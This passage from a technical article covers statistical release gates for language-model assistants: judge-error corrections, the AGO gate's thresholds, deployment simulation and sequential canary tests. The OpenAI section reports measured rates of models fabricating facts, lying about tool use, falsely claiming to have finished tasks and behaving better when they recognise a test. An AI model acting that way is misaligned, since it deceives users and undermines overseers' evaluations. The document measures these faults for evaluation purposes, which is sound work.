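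Lee and colleagues show that PPI gives biased estimates if faults are more or less common in the calibration set than in the large sample. Rogan-Gladen does not have this weakness. For example, a calibration set of 20 faulty and 200 good answers is 9 percent faulty. With that set, PPI would on average estimate 2.2 percent for a prompt with a true rate of 1 percent, and the gate would tend to block a good prompt. A team that adds extra faulty answers to its calibration set should use Rogan-Gladen or the test from Feng and colleagues, because PPI needs a calibration set drawn at random from the candidate's own answers.

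### Rules of thumb from evalstats

Arawjo built PPI++ into evalstats, a free Python package from September 2026 that adjusts nine common statistical tests to account for judge error. The accompanying simulations show that high agreement between the judge and people is not enough to prevent false findings. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as "almost perfect". In simulations with yes-or-no scores and a biased judge whose kappa was 0.81, tests on the raw judge scores found a difference between two equally good systems about 37 percent of the time. With PPI, the rate stayed close to the intended 5 percent.

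Arawjo recommends measuring ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's. It gives the number of labels that the human labels are worth once the judge's scores are added:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

where n is the number of human labels and N the total number of answers. A judge with ρ² of 0.4 makes the labels worth roughly one and a half times their number, and Arawjo advises aiming for at least that. Below about 0.2, the judge is not worth using. The support assistant's judge has a ρ² of about 0.23 when 2 percent of answers are faulty but only 0.13 when 1 percent are. It fails Arawjo's test for exactly the prompts that the team would want to ship.

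The package also requires at least 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends 30. Those numbers are reasonable for comparing average scores but far too low for a gate with a 2 percent limit. If the true fault rate is 2 percent, a random sample of 30 answers has no faults 55 percent of the time. When that happens, the PPI++ test that Feng and colleagues describe sets λ to 0 and gives a fault rate of 0 with a standard error of 0, so the candidate passes the gate. The ordinary normal approximation fails in the same way, and adding 10,000 answers judged by the language model does not prevent it.

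When the judge and people agree on every answer in the calibration set, Arawjo suggests adding one invented false flag and one invented miss. With 30 fault-free answers, this would raise the fault rate in the human labels to 1 in 32, which is over the limit, so the gate would block the release. For a limit this low, it is safer to use PPI++ only when the calibration set has at least several faults, and otherwise to apply the exact binomial rule to the human labels.

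A calibration set can be overfitted just like a test set, so Arawjo wants separate data for choosing or tuning a judge, as do Feng and colleagues.

### Using old calibration for a new release

A team that ships every week may want to calibrate its judge once and reuse the calibration for later candidates. Rogan-Gladen allows this but assumes that the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same from one candidate to the next. PPI requires a new calibration for each candidate, because each correction applies only to that candidate's answers.

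Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on MMLU-Pro with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate on biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points behind in the raw scores and 33 points behind after a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same calibration set for both models. The judge distinguished right from wrong answers much better for Qwen, where its true and false positive rates differed by 38 points, than for Gemma, where they differed by 9. PPI++, with separate calibration for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points, and its 95 percent interval excluded the true value.

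Biology was the worst case. On mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's quality didn't differ detectably between them, but shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in judge quality between models with a confidence interval, and considers a small difference necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration safely.

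A release gate that reuses an old calibration can pass a bad candidate when a new prompt makes good answers easier for the judge to recognise. Suppose the judge's FPR was 5 percent on the old prompt's answers but is 2 percent on the new prompt's, perhaps because they are shorter. If the new prompt hallucinates 4 percent of the time, the judge flags 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.04, or 5.5 percent, of its answers. Even with a very large calibration set from the old prompt, the gate passes any candidate with up to about 6.3 percent of 10,000 answers flagged, so it would promote this one at twice the allowed hallucination rate. A team that reuses its calibration should at least label a fresh sample for each release and check whether the FPR has changed.

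### Judges that err more for some groups or topics

If the judge's error rates differ between groups, they can create a gap or hide one. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses refunds to 1 percent of both English and Spanish speakers. If the judge catches 90 percent of wrong refusals in both languages but wrongly flags 2 percent of the other answers in English and 5 percent in Spanish, it flags 2.9 percent of all English answers and 5.9 percent of all Spanish ones. The measured gap would be 3 points, although the true rates are equal. Now suppose the judge has no false flags but catches 90 percent of wrong refusals in English and 45 percent in Spanish. True rates of 2 percent in English and 4 percent in Spanish would both be measured as 1.8 percent, hiding the 2-point gap.

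Arawjo found such an error in real data. Six judges from different providers scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed with those of trained raters at a kappa of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial agreement". The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on being busy and slightly underrated those on distance learning. After a PPI correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant. When the correction was repeated 300 times with different essays labelled, the test found a difference 5 percent of the time.

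The judge's error may also depend on whose labels count as correct. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual human raters. On two datasets, the disagreement rate did not differ between demographic groups, but on a third, the model's labels differed from those of Black raters 38 percent of the time and from those of raters from other ethnic groups 23 to 30 percent of the time. A judge calibrated on the majority's labels could therefore understate how often answers offend a minority.

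*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to fix the judge itself when its task is to choose the better of two answers. The paper defines bias as a mismatch, within an identifiable group of cases, between the judge's confidence that an answer is better and how often people prefer that answer. It aims for multicalibration, which means that the two match in every group at each level of confidence.

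A gate that limits gaps between groups still needs human labels from each group to check this. With 200 answers labelled good in each language, uncertainty about the two false positive rates alone would add more than 3 points to the upper bound on the gap, so the assistant could not meet a 2-point limit even if its true gap were zero.

### Using the judge to choose what people read

A judge can also be used to choose which answers people grade, with the rate calculated from people's grades alone. Choi and colleagues test a version of this that sorts answers into bands by the tested model's stated confidence. People grade a random sample from each band, and each band counts in proportion to its share of all answers. The confidence figures can be badly wrong without biasing the result, because they are used only to sort the answers.

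The error depends heavily on how the team divides its labels among the bands. With 200 labels on GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each band got labels in proportion to its size, but 4.6 points when every band got the same number. The equal split was less accurate than a simple random sample that ignored the bands, which would have had an error of about 2.8 points.

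The support team could instead sort the answers by the judge's verdict. If 1 percent of 10,000 answers are faulty, the judge flags about 585, including 90 of the 100 faulty ones. People could read all the flagged answers, and the 90 faulty ones would account for 0.9 points of the 2 percent limit. After an allowance for sampling error, the team would still have to show that fewer than about 1 percent of the unflagged answers are faulty, which takes a sample of at least 299 with no faults. The team would need nearly 900 labels in total, only slightly fewer than the 969 for a direct test. But the developers would have about 90 hallucinations to learn from, compared with about 10 from 969 random answers.

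## How often a gate in use promotes a worse version

A gate in regular commercial use can still have a high risk of promoting a worse version. The Italian consulting firm Protom Group has a gate called AGO for retrieval-based assistants, which look up a client's documents and answer from them. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes the gate and reports simulations of how often it promotes a version that has become worse.

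AGO's regression gate compares the candidate with the baseline instead of with a fixed limit. By default, it allows a drop of up to 3 percentage points in the share of test cases that pass. A false promotion here means promoting a candidate that is worse than the baseline by 3 points or more. Protom's clients usually have only tens to a few hundred test cases for this comparison.

### Four possible decisions

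AGO checks each answer in three layers. Fixed rules look for required documents and forbidden phrases, guardrails look for problems such as leaked personal data, and a judge scores whether the documents are relevant, whether the answer sticks to them and whether it addresses the question. Each test case then gets one of four decisions:

- "Not evaluable" means that AGO has no results for the case.
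- "Block" means that the answer failed a critical check, such as the one for personal data, or another check that the client has chosen to make blocking.
- "Manual review" means that it failed some other check that counts towards the decision.
- "Promote" covers everything else.

The gate blocks a version if any case is blocked, and promotes it only if every case gets "promote". Any other version goes to a person for review, unless none of its cases could be evaluated.

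AGO never counts missing evidence as a pass. If the judge returns a malformed score, AGO marks the check as failed, records the reason, and sends the case to review. It doesn't record a zero, because that would look the same as the score for a terrible answer. This rule is sound for judging a single version but can distort comparisons between versions. Only cases with the decision "promote" count as passes, so if the judge malfunctions during the baseline's run, the baseline's pass rate falls and a worse candidate can look as good as the baseline. A team should rerun the affected cases before comparing versions.

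### Estimating the risk of a regression

For the comparison, AGO divides the test cases into categories and computes a beta distribution for each version's pass rate in each category, starting from a uniform prior. It then draws random pass rates from these distributions and weights them by category. The share of draws in which the candidate is more than 3 points below the baseline is the estimated risk of a regression:

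ρ = P(candidate's pass rate < baseline's pass rate − 0.03, given the data)

AGO blocks the candidate if ρ is at least 80 percent. Its default profile sends the candidate to review if ρ is between 50 and 80 percent, and a stricter profile starts review at 40 percent. If ρ is below the profile's review threshold, the comparison favours promotion.

Suppose the baseline passes 173 of 200 cases and the candidate passes 169, a drop of 2 points. The estimated risk that the candidate's true pass rate is more than 3 points lower than the baseline's is about 38 percent, and even the stricter profile promotes the candidate.

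The rule that every case must pass is far more demanding than the comparison with the baseline. At the pass rates that Zeloni and colleagues simulate, the baseline itself would pass all of 20 cases only about 5 percent of the time. They say the comparison supports the case-by-case decision and never overrides a block. Their simulation tests only the comparison, so its results apply to a team that releases a version when the comparison is favourable, even if a few cases fail.

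The software company Verint also used a Bayesian comparison to find replacement models for a question-answering system with 5.3 million interactions a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which calibrates automatic scores against human judgments.

### A new test of the judge for each client

Because client data is private, Zeloni and colleagues tested AGO's judging on RAGBench, a public collection of questions, documents and answers from 12 datasets. Two older OpenAI models each judged the same 1,200 answers, 100 from each dataset. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that the judge scores a supported answer higher than an unsupported one. A judge that guesses gets 0.5.

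The cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 0.603, and GPT-4o scored 0.783. The cheap judge's output showed no sign of this weakness, since it never returned a malformed score and its explanations were plausible. Moving its pass threshold didn't help. In an earlier pilot with 300 answers, the 95 percent interval for its score ran from 0.495 to 0.631, so the pilot could not show that it was better than guessing.

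GPT-4o's score also varied by subject, from 0.620 on legal contracts to 0.883 on questions written by experts. With 100 answers per dataset, the lowest scores are uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way, but the range is too wide to be mostly chance. The labels in RAGBench come from language models calibrated against people, so the study measures agreement with people only indirectly.

AGO therefore requires a new validation for each client. Two people independently label at least 100 of the client's cases and settle their disagreements (30 cases are enough for a rough check). At least 30 percent of the labels must be in the rarer class. Until the validation shows, with confidence intervals, that the judge is good enough to block, its verdicts can only send cases to review. Changing the judge model also requires a new validation.

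This would catch a judge as weak as GPT-4.1 nano, but 100 labels are far too few to calibrate a judge for a limit as strict as 2 percent.

### What the simulation found

The simulated baseline passes 90 percent of general cases, 85 percent of specialist cases and 80 percent of critical ones, or 86.5 percent overall. The candidate is 5 points worse in every category, unchanged, or 5 points better. Zeloni and colleagues ran each combination 1,000 times and compared AGO with a raw-score gate that promotes unless the observed pass rate has dropped by more than 3 points. The table gives the results for AGO's stricter profile:

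| Candidate | Test cases | Raw-score gate promotes | AGO promotes | AGO sends to review | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| | 30 | 37.4% | 35.1% | 41.3% | 23.6% |
| | 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 40.8% | 24.7% |
| | 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Unchanged | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 10.3% |
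| | 30 | 56.3% | 52.7% | 38.1% | 9.2% |
| | 50 | 67.9% | 60.7% | 31.7% | 7.6% |
| | 100 | 76.6% | 70.0% | 25.2% | 4.8% |
| | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 20 | 76.7% | 71.5% | 24.4% | 4.1% |
| | 30 | 82.3% | 78.9% | 19.6% | 1.5% |
| | 50 | 89.7% | 85.1% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| | 100 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

AGO promotes fewer bad candidates than the raw-score gate at every sample size, but it also promotes fewer good ones. If a third of a team's candidates fell into each group, 19 percent of the versions AGO promoted with 50 test cases would be worse than the baseline, almost the same share as with the raw-score gate. With 200 cases, the share would be 11 percent for AGO and 14 percent for the raw-score gate.

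The default profile does no better than the raw-score gate. It promotes 30 to 44 percent of the worse candidates, 61 to 83 percent of the unchanged ones and 77 to nearly 100 percent of the better ones.

A drop of 5 points is plausible. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three OpenAI models the same 900 questions 50 times each. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on difficult mathematics and 3.9 points on following instructions from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulation with 200 cases, AGO's stricter profile would have about a 30 percent chance of promoting a candidate that was 4 points worse.

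### Why so many worse versions pass

AGO's stricter profile promotes a candidate whenever the estimated risk is under 40 percent. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian rule for a single rate gives nearly the same results as the exact test, as it did for the support assistant and as *P-value* (2018) also finds. The results are also close when the rule compares two rates with enough data. The stricter profile therefore behaves like a test with α at 40 percent, and a candidate exactly 3 points worse passes about 40 percent of the time, regardless of how many cases the team uses.

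The same reasoning explains the default profile, which promotes a version when the estimated risk is under 50 percent. That happens roughly when the observed drop is under 3 points, which is also when the raw-score gate promotes, so the two apply nearly the same rule.

More test cases help the gate reject candidates that are well beyond the margin. But with the 40 percent threshold, a team would need about 1,300 cases per version to have only a 5 percent chance of promoting a candidate that was 5 points worse.

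The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives three ways to choose such a threshold. A sponsor can calibrate the threshold to a false-positive rate, usually 2.5 percent. If the prior accurately reflects what people knew before the trial, the sponsor can interpret the probability directly. The sponsor can also weigh the harm of each kind of mistake.

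AGO's 40 percent threshold is hard to defend in any of these ways. As a false-positive rate it is very high. The uniform prior treats pass rates of 10 percent and 87 percent as equally plausible, but a team does not believe that about an assistant already in use. Zeloni and colleagues chose this prior so that the evidence for a candidate comes only from its own run, which makes decisions easier to audit. Promoting at a risk of just under 40 percent makes sense only if a regression does at most 1.5 times as much harm as a needless review. Zeloni and colleagues describe a needless review as taking a consultant's time and a regression as causing a production incident. A threshold of 5 percent would suit a regression that does 19 times as much harm as a needless review.

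### What a 5 percent rule would do

Suppose AGO promoted a candidate only when the estimated risk was under 5 percent. The last column below and the other two figures for a candidate 3 points worse use the normal approximation. All these figures are for 200 cases per version.

| Candidate's true change | Raw-score gate promotes | AGO's stricter profile promotes | 5 percent rule promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
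| 5 points worse | 29% | 22% | about 1% |
| 3 points worse | about 50% | about 40% | about 5% |
| Unchanged | 82% | 76% | about 22% |
| 5 points better | nearly 100% | 99% | about 82% |

The 5 percent rule promotes almost none of the clearly worse candidates, but it also holds back nearly four in five unchanged ones. With 200 cases, a candidate must pass about six more cases than the baseline to show that it is not 3 points worse.

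To give an unchanged candidate an 80 percent chance of promotion, the team needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.115 + 0.115)/0.03² ≈ 1,600

cases per version, where 0.115 is the variance of a single result, averaged over the three categories. That is several times what most of AGO's clients have.

Using the same cases for both versions can reduce this number. AGO treats the two runs as independent even when they share cases, which makes the gate more cautious, as Zeloni and colleagues point out. The effect is modest. If results on the same case had a correlation of 0.5, the stricter profile would promote about 13 percent of candidates that were 5 points worse, instead of 22 percent. A paired test would gain more from the shared cases. If 10 percent of cases changed between pass and fail, about 690 cases would be enough for such a test to meet the 5 percent rule. Zeloni and colleagues list a paired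 comparison as future work.

The team can also check a Bayesian threshold before using it. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, goes through all 1,326 possible results of a trial with 50 treated patients and 25 controls. With uniform priors and a response rate of 30 percent in both groups, requiring a probability above 97.2 percent that the treatment is better gives a false-positive rate of 2.25 percent. The next looser threshold gives 2.57 percent, just over the target. These rates hold only for that response rate, so a team should repeat the calculation for a range of plausible pass rates. AGO would also need more random draws, because the 121 per comparison used in the simulation leave a standard error of about 2 percentage points on an estimated risk of 5 percent.

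Results from other kinds of models suggest that a strict gate is worthwhile. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested updates to conventional machine-learning models on five datasets. Of the updates accepted simply because they scored higher in validation, 12.5 to 25.6 percent performed the same or worse on new data. A gate that required the lower confidence bound on the gain to exceed a margin cut this to at most 1.7 percent. That gate requires an improvement, so it is stricter than one that only has to rule out a regression.

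### The defence that people review the rest

Zeloni and colleagues stress that AGO does not make the final decision on its own, because consultants review whatever it does not promote. This addresses the complaint that the gate blocks too many good versions, since a reviewer can release them. But it doesn't help with false promotions, because promoted versions skip the review. With 200 cases, 22 percent of the candidates that were 5 points worse would ship based on the comparison.

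People may also look less closely at a version once the gate has approved it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how users of automated systems, in aviation for example, overlook problems the systems fail to flag.

If anything, human review is a reason for a lower threshold. When a needless hold takes only some of a consultant's time, the gate can hold back more candidates. At 5 percent, most unchanged versions would go to a person, which is reasonable when 200 cases are too few to show whether a candidate is worse.

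Reviewers also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44 percent of the errors researchers had planted. At 200 cases, AGO's stricter profile sends another 42 percent of the worse candidates to review. If reviewers missed 56 percent of those, about 45 percent of all the worse candidates would reach production. Consultants work from a list of failed cases and may well do better, but Zeloni and colleagues don't report how often they catch a worse candidate.

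### Choosing the margin

Statisticians call AGO's 3 points a non-inferiority margin. The idea comes from drug trials, where a new treatment may be worth using even if it is slightly less effective than the old one, perhaps because it is cheaper or easier to take. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely above the margin. This limits the chance of wrongly accepting a treatment to 2.5 percent.

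Spotify applies the same test to changes in its app. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) start by assuming that a change has made a measure worse by the full margin, and choose the sample size so that a harmless change will usually pass. Spotify also tests whether each measure has got worse at all, because a loss smaller than the margin can still be real.

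Strict tests with a 3-point margin often give results near the cutoff for passing. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used one to check whether compressed code-writing models were no more than 3 points worse than less compressed ones on 542 tasks. At two of the three model sizes reported, the adjusted p-value was 0.051, so the compressed model narrowly failed at the 5 percent level.

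A margin of 3 points may also be far too generous. For an assistant with a pass rate of 86.5 percent, a 3-point drop means about a fifth more failures. For the support assistant, with a hallucination rate of 1 percent, a 3-point rise would mean four times as many hallucinations. A 1-point margin would suit the support assistant better, and would take about 1,200 answers per version to give an unchanged version an 80 percent chance of passing.

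Whether a drop exceeds the margin can depend on the scoring rules. The 3.9-point drop that Xu and Wu found in instruction following shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. This upgrade might break a program that parses the assistant's answers, but a person reading them would hardly notice the change.

A weak judge can cause a regression gate to promote a worse version by making the drop in quality look smaller than it is. The European Medicines Agency warns that poor measurement in a trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely. AGO compares pass rates without correcting them for the judge's errors. If a judge flags 70 percent of faulty answers and 20 percent of good ones, a true drop of 5 points appears as 2.5 points. That is within the margin, so with enough cases the gate would almost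 always promote the candidate, even with a 5 percent rule.

Small permitted losses can also add up. If each of ten releases is 2 points worse than the one before, every release is within the margin, but the pass rate falls from 86.5 to 66.5 percent. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that checking each category of task only against the current version sets no fixed limit on the category's total loss, beyond any limit that comes from requiring the average to rise. It recommends comparing each candidate with the original version, or with the best score so far in each category. In its experiments with a language model that edits prompts, a category had a serious loss at some point in 13 of 30 runs when only the average counted, and in none of 30 with either recommended comparison. A team that uses AGO could keep its first approved version as a permanent second baseline, or add a fixed limit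 on the fault rate.

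## Testing on simulated and live traffic

A gate's bound applies only to the kind of use that its test cases represent. Suppose the support assistant hallucinates on 6 percent of billing questions and 1 percent of all others. If billing makes up 10 percent of the test set, the true rate for that mix is 1.5 percent, and a large enough test will show that it is under the 2 percent limit. But if billing makes up 30 percent of customers' questions, the rate in live use is 2.5 percent. Adding more test questions in the old proportions would only bring the bound closer to 1.5 percent.

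A team can test the candidate under conditions closer to real use by running it on past conversations or by giving it to some customers.

### Replaying past conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested the first approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). After removing identifying details, they sampled user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They cut off each conversation after the sampled message and had the candidate model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the replies for 20 kinds of fault. The share of replies with a given fault was the forecast of how often GPT-5 Thinking would find that fault in real replies after release.

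The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered their forecasts before its release. They later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Here are five of the 20 rates, per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
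| Claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult conversations.

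The data did not support the main registered hypothesis, that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming GPT-5.2's rates would continue (p = 0.66). The second registered hypothesis was that they would be more accurate than forecasts based on the difficult conversations. That comparison gave p = 0.047, but only after the researchers had seen the outcomes and corrected an error, so they do not treat it as confirmed.

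The first row of the table matters most for a hallucination gate. It counts a statement only if the model's reasoning indicated that it was untrue, so it leaves out honest mistakes. The forecast was 0.13 percent and the actual rate was 0.32 percent. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, its 95 percent upper bound would be 0.14 percent. The model would have easily passed a gate with a limit of 0.2 percent, although its actual rate in use was 60 percent above that limit.

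Sampling error can't explain a forecast error that large. To find the cause, the researchers also reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the live service rather than from changes in what people asked. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software, a problem they have since fixed. Without such differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A support team that replays conversations should therefore run the candidate with the same search index, tools and settings as the live assistant.

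Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, because an order lookup may now give a different result than it did in the original conversation, and a candidate under test should not issue real refunds. In a separate experiment on coding tasks, a second model simulated the tools' responses. When the simulating model could see the original conversation, the code and records of past tool calls, another model could not tell the simulated runs from real ones better than chance.

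Replayed conversations also look less like a test, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with customers. A model asked to spot evaluations flagged at least 98.9 percent of runs from OpenAI's traditional tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

The forecasts still cover only part of ChatGPT's use. The sample left out business accounts, developers' applications, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Fault rates also changed from week to week, often by more than they typically changed between one model and the next, so a bound based on March's questions may not hold in May.

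A company with a new product has no past conversations to replay, but it can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a rough substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that 95 percent of WildChat forecasts fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of 11. Such forecasts can help a team decide which faults to look for, but they are far too imprecise to show that a rate is below a 2 percent limit.

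### Fewer than ten cases in 700,000

The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misaligned behaviour, meaning one that nobody had listed in advance, at a rate of about 0.00286 percent or more. The researchers used an automated audit to search about 700,000 real conversations from the second and third weeks after release. They assumed that the audit would find any new kind with at least 10 cases in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds.

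The threshold comes from the exact binomial rule with nine cases allowed and α set at 0.5 percent instead of the usual 5 percent. A fault with a true rate of 0.00286 percent would appear an average of 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The audit found no new kind of fault, which was consistent with the hypothesis.

Dividing the 5 percent among ten kinds of fault limits the chance of missing any of them. Testing the hypothesis alone doesn't require this division, for the same reason that a prompt with several limits needs no correction. If even one kind of fault were too common, the audit could reach the wrong conclusion only by missing that kind. Using the full 5 percent for each kind would lower the threshold to 0.00224 percent.

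The assumption that the audit can detect a fault from 10 cases matters more. If it needed 20, the threshold would rise to 0.0048 percent. The evidence that 10 are enough is thin because it comes from one fairly common fault, the calculator trick, which the audit would have caught before GPT-5.1's release. Williams and colleagues also point out that a catastrophic failure in one of every 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

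The audit used real traffic, so it checked a model already in use. A team could apply the same rule to simulated replies before release, but the simulation would add its own errors. OpenAI has started using deployment simulation alongside its other pre-release checks, according to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

### Canary releases and repeated looks

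In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version while everyone else keeps the old one. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a canary for a language-model system that takes about 10 percent of live traffic. The system scores both versions continuously and returns to the old one automatically if the new one does worse. The paper includes this second stage because a version can do well on a curated test set and still fail on unusual real documents.

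Since results arrive one at a time, the team can check them at any moment, which causes a problem for the exact test. Its 5 percent cap assumes a single check at a sample size chosen beforehand. Suppose the support team grades the canary's answers as they come in and promotes the candidate the first time the exact test passes:

| When the team applies the exact test | Chance of promotion at a true rate of 2% |
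|---|---|
| Once, at 149 answers | 4.9% |
| At 149 and 236 | 7.5% |
| At 149, 236, 313 and 386 | 10.7% |
| After every answer, up to 969 | about 17% |

With no maximum, the error rate of a repeated test climbs towards 100 percent, as *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes.

Many canary tests treat the new version as no worse than the old one unless the data show that it is worse. Checking the results repeatedly then causes false alarms rather than false promotions. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions, with up to 5,000 observations of each. Two standard tests, applied after every new pair of observations, gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons.

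Switching to a Bayesian calculation doesn't restore the cap. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues for Bayesian stopping rules because the updated distribution depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the team stopped. That is true, but with a uniform prior the pass marks are almost the same as the exact test's, so a team that checked after every answer would still promote a prompt whose true rate is at the limit about 17 percent of the time.

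### Sequential tests

Like Dodge and Romig, Abraham Wald was working on quality control when he developed tests in the 1940s for data that arrive one at a time. His test compares two explanations of the results. For the support assistant, these could be a true rate of 1 percent, at which the team would gladly ship, and a true rate of 2 percent, the limit. The team keeps a running ratio of the results' probability under the first explanation to their probability under the second.

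The ratio starts at 1. Each good answer multiplies it by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, and each hallucination by 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. The team promotes the prompt if the ratio reaches 20 and blocks it if the ratio falls to 0.2. A prompt with no hallucinations passes after 296 answers, and each hallucination adds about 69 answers to that total. Three hallucinations in the first 49 answers block the prompt.

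The upper threshold is 1/α. The ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair if the true rate is at the limit and unfavourable if the rate is above it. A gambler who starts such a game with 1 dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however often the team checks the ratio. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the same ratio and threshold in a monitor that raises an alarm while a model is still producing an answer.

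These are approximate results for the support assistant:

| True rate | Chance of promotion | Average number of answers graded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 450 |
| 1% | 85% | 730 |
| 2% (the limit) | 4% | 420 |
| 4% | under 0.1% | 100 |

The fixed test with 969 answers has similar error rates but always needs all 969. The sequential test saves the most answers on very bad prompts, which is useful in a canary because every answer goes to a real customer. At a true rate of 4 percent, the fixed test would expose customers to about 39 hallucinations, and the sequential test to about 4. But nobody knows in advance how long the sequential test will take, and a prompt with a true rate between 1 and 2 percent can keep it running well past 969 answers. The team can cap the number of answers and block any prompt that reaches the cap, which adds false blocks but no false promotions.

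*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) brought tests of this kind to website experiments, where people watch a dashboard and stop when they like the result. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes an experimentation service that Adobe built on bounds that hold at every sample size. Spotify instead uses group sequential tests, which divide the allowed error over a series of checks. According to Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, the choice depends mainly on whether data arrive in batches and whether the team can estimate the largest sample it will reach. Group sequential tests suit a support team whose reviewers grade a batch every Friday.

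### Canary tests at Netflix

Netflix uses sequential tests as gates for new versions of its apps. Lindon and colleagues introduced them after seeing developers repeatedly run tests designed to be run once. One measure is the delay between pressing play and the video starting. The gate compares the whole distribution of delays, not just the average, because a long delay matters more to people whose connections are already slow.

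In one canary, the sequential test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds, at a 1 percent risk of a false alarm. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on some devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. The older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. In the simulation with 100 pairs of identical versions, the test gave no false alarms.

These quick results are findings of harm. When there is no harm, a second rule can end the test by accepting the new version once the upper bound on the difference is below a tolerance the developer chose. This rule matches a promotion gate, but it needs far more data. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, the bound used at Netflix would need about 82,000 observations of each version, even if the observed distributions were identical. Netflix's devices report such data automatically,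 while a support team would have to pay for every grade. Most of those observations are needed because the bounds are loose and cover whole distributions, so Wald's ratio is a better fit for yes-or-no faults.

Some faults take time to appear, such as crashes caused by an app slowly using up a device's memory. Lindon and Kallus (2026) study these crashes in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*. Their method counts the devices that have crashed so far and gives bounds that hold at every moment. In a real canary test with devices split evenly between two versions, it detected an increase in crashed devices almost immediately. A wrong answer about refunds can take much longer to detect, because the customer may discover it only when the money doesn't arrive.

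Lindon and Kallus also warn against declaring a winner early when conditions change over time. If the support team's canary passes on a Monday afternoon, the result covers only Monday's questions. The team can block a bad prompt immediately but should wait for at least a full week of traffic before promoting a good one.

### A limit for each question

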